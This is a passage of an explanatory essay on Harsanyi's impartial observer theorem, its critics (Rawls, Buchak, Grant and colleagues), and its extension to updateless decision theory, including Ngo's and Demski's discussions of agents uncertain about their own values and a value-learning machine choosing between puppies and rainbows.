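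Plain maximin also breaks the independence axiom. Someone who prefers a sure 9 to a sure 4 should still prefer the first option when a 10% chance of 2 is mixed into both, but under maximin both lotteries are worth 2. Rawls's more exact principle avoids this problem by comparing the second worst-off people when the worst-off do equally well in two societies, and so on upwards. Applied to lotteries, this means minimising the chance of the worst outcome, then the chance of the next worst. Someone who chooses this way obeys every vNM axiom except continuity, which supports Daskal's diagnosis.

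A follower of Rawls could reject continuity by holding that there is a gap in value, perhaps between having basic liberties and lacking them. Nothing above the gap would then be worth any extra risk of falling below it. Suppose the gap lies at a utility of 3. A carries a one-third chance of falling below it and B carries none, so the observer picks B, no matter how much Ann could gain from A. If the gap lies at 1, neither arrangement risks falling below it and the observer can compare averages, which leads to A, whereas the difference principle requires B in either case.

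So a gap protects a minimum but doesn't give the worst-off priority once everyone has it. Daskal likewise concludes that rejecting continuity fails as a defence of the difference principle, though it might support part of Rawls's other principle, which protects basic liberties. He also doubts that there are many such gaps, since people who take painkillers for a headache act as if relief is worth a small enough risk to their most important projects.

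### Accidents of birth and life chances

Rawls also objected that the vNM utilities Harsanyi used express people's attitudes to gambling, which he thought have no moral significance. Harsanyi replied with an example in which someone pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000. The odds are bad, but the purchase makes sense if getting $1,000 matters to this person at least a thousand times as much as losing $5. Harsanyi took the gamble as a sign of how badly the person wants the money. His interpretation doesn't allow for two people who want something equally badly and differ only in how they feel about taking chances.

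*Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem* (Grant, Kajii and colleagues, 2010) accommodates them by separating two kinds of lottery. An identity lottery, or "accident of birth", determines who the observer will be, and only the observer faces it, in imagination. An outcome lottery, or "life chance", is a real risk that Ann or Bob faces in life.

Harsanyi assumed that the observer satisfies independence for both kinds of lottery and for any mixture of them. Grant and colleagues require the observer to satisfy it only for identity lotteries, and each individual to satisfy it for outcome lotteries. They keep Harsanyi's principle of acceptance, so an observer who is certain to be Ann ranks Ann's risks as Ann does.

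Let zᵢ be the probability of being person i, let ℓ be an outcome lottery, and let Uᵢ(ℓ) be person i's own expected utility from it. In outline, the theorem then works like this:

1. Hold ℓ fixed and vary only who the observer might be. By independence over identity lotteries, the observer's value for the whole situation is the average Σ zᵢ V(i, ℓ), where V(i, ℓ) is the value of facing ℓ as person i.
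2. By acceptance, V(i, ℓ) puts outcome lotteries in the same order as Uᵢ(ℓ). Two functions can do this without being equal, as long as one is an increasing transformation of the other. So V(i, ℓ) = φᵢ(Uᵢ(ℓ)) for some increasing function φᵢ.
3. Substituting gives

   V = Σᵢ zᵢ φᵢ(Uᵢ(ℓ))

Under Harsanyi's stronger premise, each φᵢ has to be a straight line, and the formula becomes a sum of expected utilities again.

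With the weaker premise, the observer can care who bears a risk. Suppose a coin toss decides whether someone gets a prize. The observer assigns a value of 1 to being either Ann or Bob with the prize, and 0 to being either without it. Ann is comfortable with risk and Bob hates it. Harsanyi's observer values the toss at 0.5 whoever faces it. But if φ is U for Ann and U² for Bob, the toss is worth 0.5 to the observer as Ann and only 0.25 as Bob, so the observer would rather face it as Ann.

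Grant and colleagues can also accommodate Peter Diamond's concern that Harsanyi ignores the fairness of giving everyone a chance. Let φ be the square root for both people. Giving the prize to Ann outright is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 to the observer, who might be either of them. Tossing a coin for it is worth more, ½ × √0.5 + ½ × √0.5 ≈ 0.71.

Harsanyi answered that any such coin toss is superfluous, because we could regard "the great lottery of (pre-)life" as having already given each child an equal chance of being each individual. An observer who agrees, and sees accidents of birth and life chances as equivalent, must use a straight line for every φᵢ, which gives Harsanyi's rule.

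But Bob never faced a lottery of birth, while a real coin toss might worry him, so it seems reasonable for an observer who adopts his feelings about risk to treat the two differently. Treating them differently doesn't always lead to more equality. Grant and colleagues describe a society whose members all dread risk, while the observer hardly minds it. The observer might prefer people's fates to be settled by the time they are born, so that nobody has to live with uncertainty.

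For Ann, Bob and Cara, the sum of square roots is this formula with φ(U) = √U and equal chances, apart from a division by three that doesn't change the ranking. A small gain then counts about 2.1 times as much for Cara at 2 as for Ann at 9. If every outcome is certain, we can call the square roots the real utilities and say that the observer averages them. But the square roots would not be vNM utilities for Ann's choices between real lotteries.

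### Being cautious on behalf of strangers

Buchak thinks expected utility theory leaves open how heavily the worst case should weigh relative to the best, even once you know how much you value each outcome and how likely it is. She considers many such weightings, or risk functions, rational, though she would call it unreasonable never to leave home for fear of a car accident. Cautious and bolder observers therefore disagree again behind the veil.

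Kariv and Zame (2008), in *Piercing the Veil of Ignorance*, approach a similar problem differently. For each distribution of income, they find the amount that the chooser would consider equally good to receive if everyone else got nothing. Replacing each distribution with this amount turns a choice behind the veil into an ordinary gamble with the chooser's own money. Under assumptions that rule out extreme spite and extreme altruism, people's choices behind the veil therefore follow from their everyday attitudes to risk and to other people's incomes. If those attitudes are a matter of taste, being behind the veil does not make any rule for risk especially rational.

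Buchak's solution is to look at how we take risks for other people. In her example, an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and you can't tell whether it is a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm but slightly help a pulled muscle. You might reasonably choose heat for yourself, but Buchak thinks you should choose ice for him unless you know he would take the risk. By contrast, if you are choosing ice cream for him and don't know whether he prefers chocolate or vanilla, neither flavour is the responsible default.

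She derives the Risk Principle from cases like this. According to the principle, when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should use the most cautious reasonable attitude. She applies this to everyone behind the veil and keeps Harsanyi's assumptions of equal chances and common utilities. The parties then agree on a rule that gives more weight to people the lower they rank in society, but some weight to everyone. She calls this view relative prioritarianism.

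She doesn't go as far as maximin because people who are better off can also have a complaint. They might accept losing 20 units so that people below them can gain 10, but it is harder to ask them to lose 2,000 for the same gain.

With r(p) = p² and three people, the worst-off person has a weight of 5/9, the middle one 3/9 and the best-off 1/9. Buchak cites a study by Eric Nord in which people judging distributions of health also counted the worst-off about five times as much as the best-off, although most were much less cautious about their own health. She can explain the difference, since her rule for distributions uses the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk, and most reasonable people are less cautious than that. B beats A even with the less cautious r(p) = p^1.2, by 4.61 to 4.57.

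The shoulder example is convincing, but it may not apply to Harsanyi's observer, who knows what everyone is like. The Risk Principle itself requires you to use another person's attitude to risk if you know it. Buchak replies that people's actual attitudes to risk can cloud a moral judgement, so the parties should set them aside along with their identities. This is a substantial moral assumption, and a defender of the average rule could reject it.

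Nebel, in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, raises a more serious problem. He argues that once the arrangements themselves involve risk, Buchak's method can go against everyone's preferences. For an illustration, let Ann, Bob and the observer all use r(p) = p²:

| | Ann | Bob | Observer's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe plan | 3 for sure | 11 for sure | 3 + (1/2)² × 8 = 5 |
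| Risky plan | 10 or 0, on a coin toss | 10 for sure | (3/4)² × 10 = 5.63 |

Ann values the coin toss at (1/2)² × 10 = 2.5 and prefers the safe plan, and so does Bob. But the observer prefers the risky plan, which gives the observer a three-quarters chance of getting 10. This can't happen with the formula of Grant and colleagues, where raising everyone's own expected utility always raises the total. This conflict counts heavily against using Buchak's rule to find a compromise, because the rule can choose a plan that all the parties like less than another.

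Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, disputes the probabilities Buchak puts into her rule for risk, not the rule itself. To calculate their chances, the parties must know which social classes each principle of justice would produce and how many people each class would contain. Weithman doubts that anyone could know this. For example, the size of a class depends on the wages needed to fill the necessary jobs, which depend on people's tastes, what they know about their neighbours' pay, and how well labour markets work.

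Buchak had already considered the possibility of discovering that some arrangement always puts 60% of people in the upper class and 20% in each of two other classes. Knowing this wouldn't help anyone to favour themselves, so she sees no reason to hide it from the parties. Weithman answers that Rawls's veil has purposes besides impartiality. If the parties choose a principle because of facts about their own society, such as the unequal power of workers and employers, they can't use that principle to judge whether those facts are just.

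Weithman's objection would apply equally to Harsanyi, who needs the same information to compute an average. Weithman limits it to principles for a society's basic institutions and allows that Buchak's approach may suit other questions, such as distributing scarce medical resources. The objection also depends on Rawls's view that the most basic principles of justice shouldn't vary with a society's circumstances. It doesn't affect someone who only wants to choose between A and B, with the positions already listed.

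### Saving for later generations

Rawls did not use maximin to decide how much each generation should save for the next. The first generation would be the poorest, and nobody's saving could make it richer, so maximin would require no saving at all. Even without maximin, the parties have no reason to save if they know that they all belong to one generation, though not which one, and each wants only to live as well as possible. Their predecessors have either saved or not, and nothing the parties agree on can change that.

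In Gustafsson and Mogensen's version, the parties treat their agreement as evidence about which principles govern their institutions, rather than as the cause of any principle taking effect. That evidence is enough to make the agreement matter to parties who follow evidential decision theory. Rawls had already assumed that every generation complies with the principles of justice, so an agreement to save is evidence that earlier generations saved too. If each generation gives up 1 unit by saving and the next receives 3, anyone outside the first generation would be glad to learn that the principle is to save, because it means a net gain of 2.

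What the parties should agree on when saving has uncertain results depends on how they assign the odds. In one of Gustafsson and Mogensen's cases, the first generation can refuse to save and live at a level of 5, with no descendants. If it saves, it lives at 1, and there is an even chance that a second generation of the same size will exist and live at 13. They consider three ways to value saving:

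| How the parties assign the odds | Value of saving | Compared with 5 for not saving |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chance of each generation, counting what it can expect if it exists | (1 + 13)/2 = 7 | Better |
| Equal chance of every position that might arise | (1 + 13 + 1)/3 = 5 | Equal |
| Even odds for the chance event, then equal chances among the people who exist | ½ × (1 + 13)/2 + ½ × 1 = 4 | Worse |

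They reject an equal chance of each generation because it leads to bad plans when choices come in sequence. Suppose the first generation can take one of two gambles on an event with even odds. The first gamble gives it 2 if the event happens and 10 if not. The second gives it 11 if the event doesn't happen and a further choice if it does: either 3 for itself alone, or 7 for itself and 1 for a second generation. At the further choice, the parties would pick 7 and 1, because the average of 4 is more than 3. Expecting this, they value the second gamble at ((7 + 11)/2 + 1)/2 = 5 and the first at (2 + 10)/2 = 6. So they take the first and get 2 or 10, when taking the second and then choosing 3 would have given the same people 3 or 11.

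Giving every possible position an equal chance leads to a similar failure. Taking the chance event first avoids this, so Gustafsson and Mogensen conclude that the parties would maximise expected average well-being. In the choice between A and B, the population is fixed and nothing is uncertain, so this is the ordinary average rule, and the parties pick A.

Gustafsson and Mogensen assume that the parties maximise expected utility. They mention Buchak's rule as an alternative but set it aside because of its known difficulties with sequences of choices. Treating the agreement as evidence gives self-interested parties a reason to save, but a cautious party who prefers B to A could also treat it as evidence without changing that preference.

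## Restating the argument for an agent that chooses a policy in advance

An updateless agent maximises expected utility, so it already follows Harsanyi's rule for risk. How closely it otherwise resembles his observer depends on whether, when judging its policies, it sets aside only what it knows about its circumstances or also what it knows about its own values.

### Unknown circumstances and unknown values

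The agent might be in any of n situations. Situation i has prior probability pᵢ, and in it the agent has the utility function uᵢ. The agent can observe its own values, so a policy π can prescribe one action if the agent likes wine and another if it likes bread. We write uᵢ(π) for the expected utility of policy π, as measured by uᵢ, if situation i is the actual one.

If only the circumstances are unknown, every uᵢ is the same function u. The agent picks the policy with the highest value of

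V(π) = Σᵢ pᵢ u(oᵢ)

where oᵢ is the outcome of π in situation i. This is standard updateless decision theory. In the counterfactual mugging, for example, the agent wants money whichever way the coin lands, and the coin affects only how much it gets. McAllister likewise specifies one utility function before the agent has observed anything. The agent averages over outcomes but not over values.

If the values are unknown too, the functions differ, and the agent needs some way to combine them. The natural candidate is

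V(π) = Σᵢ pᵢ uᵢ(π)

This is Harsanyi's formula with pᵢ in place of 1/n. An agent that doesn't know its circumstances is like Vickrey's chooser, who keeps the same tastes in every position, while one that doesn't know its values is like Harsanyi's observer. The formula requires a probability for each situation, which must be supplied separately, and, like Harsanyi's, a common scale for the utility functions.

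A policy can also choose wine for one set of tastes and bread for another, which Harsanyi's observer couldn't do when everyone had to get the same thing. Suppose a fair coin gives the agent either Ann's tastes or Bob's, and the agent finds out which before it eats. With the same utilities as before, always choosing wine is worth 2 and always choosing bread is worth 1.5. Planning to have wine with Ann's tastes and bread with Bob's is worth ½ × 4 + ½ × 2 = 3, because the agent gets what it prefers either way.

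### What the formula averages

In *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*, Dietrich and Jabarian (2021) reach the same comparison from a different starting point. They consider someone who is unsure which of several standards of value is correct, such as a parent who wonders how much a child's autonomy matters. This person gives each standard a probability and can use these probabilities to average the values that the standards assign to an option. Formally, the probability that a standard is correct corresponds to the observer's probability of being a particular person. Dietrich and Jabarian note that equal probabilities are important for social ethics but have no special role here, because you needn't find every standard equally credible.

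They also point out that "the average value" is ambiguous when the standards themselves dislike risk. In their example, you are equally confident in two standards. Both would rate a coin toss between something worth 4 and something worth 0 at only 1, not at the average of 2. You have two options:

- The disputed option has a certain outcome, which one standard values at 4 and the other at 0.
- The risky option is a coin toss between two outcomes. The standards agree that one is worth 4 and the other 0.

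Either way, you have an even chance of ending up with 4 or 0. What the options are worth depends on which kinds of uncertainty you penalise:

| Uncertainty you penalise | Disputed option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| Only uncertainty about what will happen | 2 | 1 |
| Only uncertainty about what is valuable | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 2 | 2 |

The usual rule in the literature on moral uncertainty averages each standard's own rating of an option, which gives the top row. Dietrich and Jabarian aim to define the four rules rather than choose among them.

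The ambiguity disappears if each standard rates a gamble at the average of its outcomes, as a vNM utility function does. Both standards then rate the coin toss at 2, and every rule gives 2 for both options, so Σ pᵢuᵢ(π) is well defined for vNM utilities. Dietrich and Jabarian would say that this sum may average the wrong thing, because they side with Sen against Harsanyi and deny that a person's vNM utility has to measure what is valuable to that person. If it doesn't, they would average the "true" utilities instead. The formula of Grant and colleagues can do this if its curves φᵢ convert vNM utility into true utility.

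### Going back to before you had your values

An agent needs the formula only if it sets aside its own values. The AI researcher Richard Ngo considered having the agent do so because he doubted that it could keep its values while forgetting everything else.

Ngo was discussing a version of updateless decision theory for agents with limited time to think. The agent goes back to an earlier state of knowledge, briefly looks for the policy that seems best from there, and then applies that policy to what it knows now. Ngo found it suspicious that the earlier agent knows less but uses the same utility function. An agent that goes back so far that it doesn't know who or where it is seems unlikely to know what it cares about.

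Ngo first suggested treating the utility function as another input to the policy. The earlier agent would choose the policy that did best by all the utility functions it expected to have in different situations. He saw that this meant adding up the utilities of what are in effect different agents, and there is no standard method for doing that. So he had the earlier agent also choose a procedure for working out its values from its experience, in a form that allowed those values to be compared. It would look for a pair in which the policy did as well as possible by the values the procedure produced.

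Ngo then withdrew this proposal, saying only that it didn't work. One problem is that an agent able to choose both its policy and the standard for scoring it could choose a standard that gives every policy the top score. It has no reason not to, unless it already has preferences about what its values should be.

His replacement provides such preferences by having the agent go back to an earlier state of knowledge and an earlier set of preferences, including preferences about how its values should develop. The agent then chooses the policy and the procedure that are best by those earlier preferences.

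This change takes Ngo's agent further from Harsanyi's observer, because the agent again evaluates every policy with a single utility function, the one it had earlier. The earlier agent might want each of its possible later values to count in proportion to its probability, and so use Σ pᵢuᵢ(π). But it might want something else. For example, a 20-year-old who doesn't know whether they will care more about money or friendship at 50 might want to put friendship first either way. So if the agent goes back to its earlier preferences, we still need a reason why those preferences would favour an average.

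Ngo accepted that the earlier agent might tell you to change your utility function. He thought this no stranger than an instruction to change your policy, since you got your values from some process anyway. He also thought it brought updateless decision theory closer to being an ethical theory. But the exercise mainly made him suspicious of going back to a more ignorant agent and letting it make commitments.

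### Were the agent's preferences ever in doubt?

One person replied to Ngo that updateless decision theory had always assumed fixed preferences. An ordinary agent that learns a coin landed tails acts as if it no longer cares what would have happened after heads. An updateless agent reasons from its earlier state of knowledge to preserve the preferences it had then. If its current utility function has drifted from the original, the drift is a bug, and the current function should not influence what the agent does.

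Dai's original proposal fits this description. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the programmer writes the agent's preferences into its code, along with a list of the possible worlds it cares about. Ngo agreed with this reading of the older work and said he was offering an alternative. Both therefore accept that the step from unknown circumstances to unknown values is an addition to the theory, so someone can find Dai's reasoning about the counterfactual mugging convincing without being committed to averaging over values.

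Another reply was meant to make the addition unnecessary. The agent could say it wants to maximise some unknown quantity U, and treat the things it seems to care about, such as dogs or apples, as ways of getting U. If it discovered that it loved dogs, it would learn that dogs produce a lot of U. Its uncertainty about its values would then be uncertainty about its circumstances.

Ngo objected that nobody can observe U, so the agent would still need a procedure for inferring it from experience. The other person answered that the agent could treat the output of any such procedure as one more observation, and ordinary updateless decision theory would then apply. This seems formally right. But the agent has to choose the procedure at the start, and the procedure has to put dogs and apples on the same scale, so the problem of combining values remains.

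The person who suggested U didn't recommend it. Real agents develop their values gradually, along with the concepts they use to think about them, and don't treat everything they love as a means to some further quantity. An agent that maximised U would also be open to "mugging" by worlds where it would have cared a great deal about something easy to make. It would have to give up what it now wants for what it would have wanted there.

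Ngo didn't think this was always bad. In his example, lollipops are easy to make in world L and paperclips are hard, while in world P it is the other way round. You are in L and care only about paperclips. A lollipop-maximiser tells you that, before it knew which world it was in, it committed to giving all its resources to paperclip-maximisers in P, as long as they would give it all of theirs in L. It now wants you to give it all your resources.

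Suppose that each of you has enough resources to make either ten of the easy item or one of the hard item, and that the two worlds were equally likely.

| | Paperclips in L | Paperclips in P | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent keeps its resources | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Both keep to the deal | 0 | 20 | 10 |

The lollipop-maximiser gains just as much, so the deal is good for both of you when judged from the prior. Ngo concluded that you should pay under updateless decision theory, and said that this was basically equivalent to being mugged by worlds where you care about easy things. But the two cases differ, because you want paperclips in both L and P and so judge the deal by the same utility function throughout. The example is about unknown circumstances, and it doesn't show that you should pay for the sake of values you might have had.

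Ngo also didn't think you should accept every such deal. If a pain-maximiser pointed out that pain is easier to create than pleasure in this world and asked for all your resources, he thought agreeing would be nuts. The reply was that an agent that simply maximises expected value can't refuse if its prior gives the relevant possibilities significant probability, and that adjusting the prior to avoid bad deals only hides the problem. This seems correct for an agent that maximises Σ pᵢuᵢ(π). The formula treats a love of pain like any other value, so an agent that wants to exclude it needs some reason besides its own uncertainty.

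### Puppies and rainbows

Abram Demski's *Geometric UDT* gives a cleaner example of unknown values. Demski considers a superintelligent machine that has to learn what humans value. Learning seems to require updating on evidence, so it isn't obvious that an updateless machine could do it.

Suppose the designers have narrowed human values down to two possibilities, puppies and rainbows, and consider them equally likely. Within three seconds of being switched on, the machine will have seen enough of humanity to determine which is right. If humans value rainbows, filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 and filling it with puppies is worth 0. If they value puppies, filling it with rainbows is worth 0 and filling it with puppies is worth 90, because puppies are harder to make.

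The values so far are own-world values, which concern only what happens in the world where humans hold them. The machine can always make rainbows, always make puppies, make whichever one humans turn out to value, or make the other one. The table's middle column gives the results for these values. The last column covers a second version, in which humans who value rainbows want them just as much in the world where humans value puppies, and vice versa.

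| Policy | Own-world values | Cross-world values |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | ½ × 100 = 50 | ½ × (100 + 100) = 100 |
| Always make puppies | ½ × 90 = 45 | ½ × (90 + 90) = 90 |
| Make what humans value | ½ × 100 + ½ × 90 = 95 | ½ × 100 + ½ × 90 = 95 |
| Make the opposite | 0 | ½ × 100 + ½ × 90 = 95 |

With own-world values, the best policy is to make what humans value, which is worth 95, compared with 50 and 45 for the alternatives. The machine never updates its prior, but it behaves just like a machine that learns what humans want and then provides it.

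In the formula, what the machine makes in the rainbow world affects only the rainbow term, and what it makes in the puppy world affects only the puppy term, so the machine can maximise each term separately. The odds make no difference. If puppies had a prior probability of only 1%, the best policy would still be to make puppies in the puppy world. The scales make no difference either, because multiplying all the puppy numbers by a thousand leaves the best choice in each world the same. An agent with own-world values therefore has no need to compromise, whatever the weights.

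This changes if something else connects the worlds. Demski mentions the possibility that Omega, in the puppy world, simulates what happens in the rainbow world and creates or destroys puppies accordingly. Suppose Omega will create puppies worth 50 in the puppy world if the machine would give up rainbows worth 10 in the rainbow world. Under the prior, giving them up has an expected value of ½ × 50 − ½ × 10 = 20, so a machine following the formula would do it. This is the counterfactual mugging again, except that the coin also determines what humans value, so the rainbow-lovers bear the loss and only the puppy-lovers benefit.

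### Values that extend to other worlds

With cross-world values, the best policy is to make rainbows everywhere, which is worth 100, compared with 95 and 90 for the alternatives. If humans value puppies, the machine will learn this within three seconds but will still make rainbows instead.

Demski calls cross-world values "nosy neighbors", a name from a researcher who writes as Diffractor. The machine's utility function checks which value is correct and then scores the world it is in, for example by counting puppies in the puppy world. Demski argues that its score can still depend on another world, because one world can contain facts about another. Someone in the puppy world might run a detailed simulation of the rainbow world, and humans there might care what happens in it. Mathematics alone may be enough, since it contains descriptions of both worlds. The Game of Life is a simple mathematical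 model of cells on a grid, and anyone who cares about its patterns themselves, not just their appearance on a particular screen, already has values of this kind.

It seems reasonable for someone who hates torture to hope that there is none even in places where everybody approves of it. A sceptic might still find cross-world values irrational, because it would be odd to learn that cows have feelings and conclude that eating them would have been wrong even if they had none. That conclusion is odd because it treats a fact about cows as a fact about values. When Demski proposed calling own-world values "nice neighbors", a commenter objected that such neighbours wouldn't care if everyone around them was being tortured. Demski thinks that human values may well be cross-world, and so doesn't want to give that possibility a probability of zero.

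Dai's framework covered both kinds of value from the start. If what you want in one possible world doesn't depend on what happens in another, you can describe your preferences with a probability and a utility function for each world. Otherwise, *Towards a New Decision Theory* uses a single utility function that scores a whole list of histories, one for each world.

In Demski's second version, people care about the other world as much as their own. If humans who value rainbows instead care about rainbows in the puppy world only a fraction c as much as rainbows in their own, then making puppies in the puppy world contributes ½ × 90 = 45 to the total and making rainbows there contributes ½ × 100c = 50c. The machine therefore makes rainbows there only if c is above 0.9. If rainbows had a prior probability of 90%, puppies would contribute 0.1 × 90 = 9 and rainbows 0.9 × 100c = 90c, so the machine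 would make rainbows for any c above 0.1. The prior odds therefore affect the machine's choice once values extend to other worlds.

If every value extends equally to every world, what the machine should make in any one world depends on Σ pᵢuᵢ, summed over all the values. This sum is the same in the puppy world as in the rainbow world, so finding out which world it is in doesn't change what the machine should make. This is Harsanyi's formula again, with the odds as weights, because each world is now like a society in which Ann and Bob have to get the same good.

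Harsanyi's rule can completely override someone's preferences, as it did Bob's when it chose wine for everyone. In Demski's example, puppies get nothing despite equal odds, because a second universe of rainbows is worth as much as the first. Suppose instead that each value had diminishing returns, so that giving rainbows a share s of each universe was worth 100√s by the rainbow value and 90√(1 − s) by the puppy value. The best share for rainbows would then be about 55%, and puppies would get the rest.

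Cross-world values can also leave everyone better off. Suppose that in the lollipop and paperclip example, one agent might now be in L or P and might want either item, with all four combinations equally likely. It can still make ten of the easy item or one of the hard item.

| Policy | Average utility, own-world values | Total number of each item across the four cases |
|---|---|---|
| Make what you want | (1 + 10 + 10 + 1)/4 = 5.5 | 11 |
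| Make what is easy | (0 + 10 + 10 + 0)/4 = 5 | 20 |

If the agent cares only about its own world, it should make what it wants. If it cares about the total across all four cases, it should make whatever is easy, because that gets it 20 of its favourite item instead of 11, whichever item that is. This is the case of unknown values that Ngo had in mind, and giving up paperclips in L makes sense here only because the agent cares about the paperclips its counterparts make in P. Someone who wants puppies gets no such benefit from a policy of making rainbows everywhere.

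### Is it a mistake to make only rainbows?

A commenter on *Geometric UDT* thought the machine was right to make only rainbows, because if neither value depends on which world we are in, there is no point in finding out, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. The commenter suspected that the result looks wrong because real people aren't just uncertain about two fixed goals. They want to follow a good process for deciding between puppies and rainbows, and a properly built machine would follow that process instead of averaging.

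Demski replied that the even odds could mean two things. They could describe what we want, in which case we care about both puppies and rainbows, and the machine should indeed make rainbows. Or they could describe our uncertainty about which one we really want, in which case the best outcome is the one we really want. If that is puppies, a universe of rainbows is a catastrophe that the machine could have avoided.

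The commenter asked whether assuming cross-world values undoes this distinction. Someone who wants puppies everywhere doesn't want the rainbow-lovers in the other world to get rainbows, and vice versa. Neither wants "our values to be satisfied, whatever they are", so they don't share a wish for the machine to match its output to human values. In an earlier draft included with the reply, Demski seemed to come round to this point, but still held that we should prefer a policy we know is better by our true values, even if it scores lower by our explicit estimate of expected utility. Demski compared this to statistics, where you can look for a method that is reliable whatever the true frequency in the population is.

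Demski's proposed remedy makes the two value hypotheses bargain with each other, and it guarantees that neither does worse than it would with a machine that learned the answer and acted on it. But the guarantee doesn't cover comparisons with making rainbows everywhere. If humans want rainbows in both worlds, making rainbows everywhere gives them 200, while making what humans value gives them only 100. No policy is best by both values, so the commenter's objection stands. The case against making only rainbows has to be that it is unfair to one of the values or too risky, and the formula accounts for neither.

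As a simple fix, another commenter suggested telling the machine from the start to care only about matching the values it finds in its own world. It would then make puppies for people who want puppies. However, if people also care about what happens in other worlds, the machine would be ignoring part of what they want.

In *Coherent Care*, a later essay, Demski also questions where to draw the line between circumstances and values. The essay sorts possible worlds into groups according to what the agent might care about. It requires only that no other policy be better for some group and worse for none. With a single group, this is standard updateless decision theory. If the groups are so fine that every fact counts as a fact about values, the agent can update in the ordinary way.

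An agent could even treat Omega's coin as part of the uncertainty about what it cares about, because it wants money in the real world rather than in another one. Paying is then better for the heads group and worse for the tails group, so the agent may refuse to pay if it only looks for policies that help one group without hurting the other. Σ pᵢuᵢ(π) with equal odds still ranks paying higher, because the gain to heads outweighs the loss to tails when the two are added together. Demski says this picture is not yet fully worked out.

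## Setting the odds of being each agent

Harsanyi relied on the principle of insufficient reason to give his observer an equal chance of being each person. A well-known difficulty with this principle is that the odds depend on how the possibilities are listed, so two equally ignorant observers can arrive at different odds. Suppose Ann loves wine, while Bob and Cara prefer bread. An observer who lists people gives each of them a chance of one third, so a taste for bread gets two thirds of the weight. If the observer lists tastes instead, each taste gets half.

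Harsanyi could reply that a society is made up of people, so people are the right things to list. This is reasonable, but it is a view about who deserves equal weight and doesn't follow from ignorance. An agent unsure of its own values could just as naturally list value hypotheses.

Rawls objected that the parties have "no objective grounds" for thinking they are equally likely to be anybody, and concluded that they shouldn't use probabilities at all. Gajdos and Kandil (2006), in *The Ignorant Observer*, look for a rule that leaves room for both him and Harsanyi. Their observer treats every assignment of probabilities to identities as possible, from certainty of being Ann to certainty of being Cara. Under their strictest axioms, the observer values an arrangement at

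θ × (lowest utility) + (1 − θ) × (average utility)

where θ lies between 0 and 1, and each person's utility runs from 0 for the worst available lottery to 1 for the best. Harsanyi's rule is the case θ = 0, and Rawls's is θ = 1. Take the earlier arrangements A (9, 4, 2) and B (5, 5, 4), and suppose those utilities are on this scale, multiplied by ten. A is then worth 5 − 3θ and B about 4.67 − 0.67θ, so the observer picks B if θ is above one seventh.

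The number θ expresses how much the observer dislikes not knowing the odds. Gajdos and Kandil argue that Harsanyi assumed a neutral attitude to this uncertainty and Rawls an extreme aversion to it. They argue that rationality requires neither, and they prefer an attitude in between. However, both Rawls and Harsanyi accepted probabilities that have an objective basis, and Harsanyi wrote that a decision maker should choose them "in the light of the best information available". He proposed equal chances for an observer with no such information.

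### Letting each observer choose the odds

Mongin keeps expected utility but lets the observer assign any probabilities to the identities. A large weight on Ann's utility could then mean either that the observer thinks they are likely to be Ann or just that they measure her utility in small units. Mongin separates these two explanations by having the observer choose both between lotteries over positions with stated odds and between social arrangements without stated odds. A consistency axiom links the two sets of choices by requiring the observer to rank Ann's outcomes the same way in both when only her outcomes are at stake.

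Suppose the choices with stated odds give the familiar utilities, 4 for being Ann with wine, 1 for Ann with bread, 0 for Bob with wine and 2 for Bob with bread. Switching everyone from bread to wine then gains 3 for Ann and loses 2 for Bob. If the observer is indifferent about the switch when no odds are stated, and p is their probability of being Ann, then 3p = 2(1 − p), which makes p equal to 0.4. In general, observer k ranks arrangements by

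Wₖ(x) = Σᵢ pₖ(i) uₖᵢ(x)

The observer's choices with stated odds fix how Bob's utility scale compares with Ann's, so doubling Bob's utilities while leaving Ann's unchanged would describe a different observer.

The drawback is that the weights depend on the observer. Standard Bayesian theory requires an observer to have probabilities but doesn't determine what they should be. An observer who gives a 90% chance to being Ann and one who gives a 90% chance to being Bob both satisfy Mongin's axioms. They can disagree about arrangements even if they agree completely about how good it is to be Ann or Bob.

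Such disagreement can leave everyone worse off. Suppose Ann uses weights of 0.9 for her own utility and 0.1 for Bob's, and Bob does the reverse. Each can give up 1 unit so that the other gains 5. Ann compares a loss of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 with a gain of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and refuses. Bob refuses for the same reason. If both had agreed, each would have been 4 units better off.

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, proves a general version of this. He studies agents in distant parts of a large universe who can't communicate but may still have reason to help each other, because each agent's choice is evidence of what similar agents choose. To reach an outcome that can't be improved for one of them without hurting another, all the cooperators must maximise the same weighted sum of utilities. Caspar Oesterheld had earlier argued that the weights should also be impartial,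 but Treutlein's result doesn't require that. If Ann and Bob both used weights of 0.9 for Ann and 0.1 for Bob, Ann would keep her unit and Bob would give his up. Ann would gain 5 and Bob would lose 1, and no other combination of their choices would be better for both.

Mongin also sketches how observers could agree on the odds. If an observer knows the psychological laws that Harsanyi relied on and how often the causes of people's preferences occur, Ann's weight could be the objective probability of the causes that produce preferences like hers. These weights would usually be unequal, but every well-informed observer would use the same ones. An updateless agent does something similar if its prior reflects how likely each set of values was to arise.

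### Agents that might not exist

All n people in Harsanyi's society exist, but an updateless agent has to consider possible agents, some far less likely than others. If it gave each a weight of 1/n, a set of values with a one-in-a-billion chance of arising would count as much as one that was nearly certain to arise. Each far-fetched agent added to the list would also take weight from the likelier ones. With infinitely many possible agents, equal weights would be impossible.

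Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, compares several alternatives in *Acausal trade*. In such a trade, agents that never interact promote each other's goals because each has worked out that the others would do the same. His example has two possible agents, with utility functions u₁ and u₂, which exist with probabilities q₁ and q₂. Both exist with probability q₁₂. The probabilities q₁ and q₂ needn't add up to one, because there may be two agents or none.

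Armstrong first imagines that each utility function has a representative, a "waiting soul", who negotiates before the universe begins. The representatives could agree to maximise u₁ + u₂. But then an agent's weight would stay at 1 however small its probability of existing became, and would drop to 0 only when that probability reached zero. To avoid this jump, Armstrong prefers that they maximise q₁u₁ + q₂u₂.

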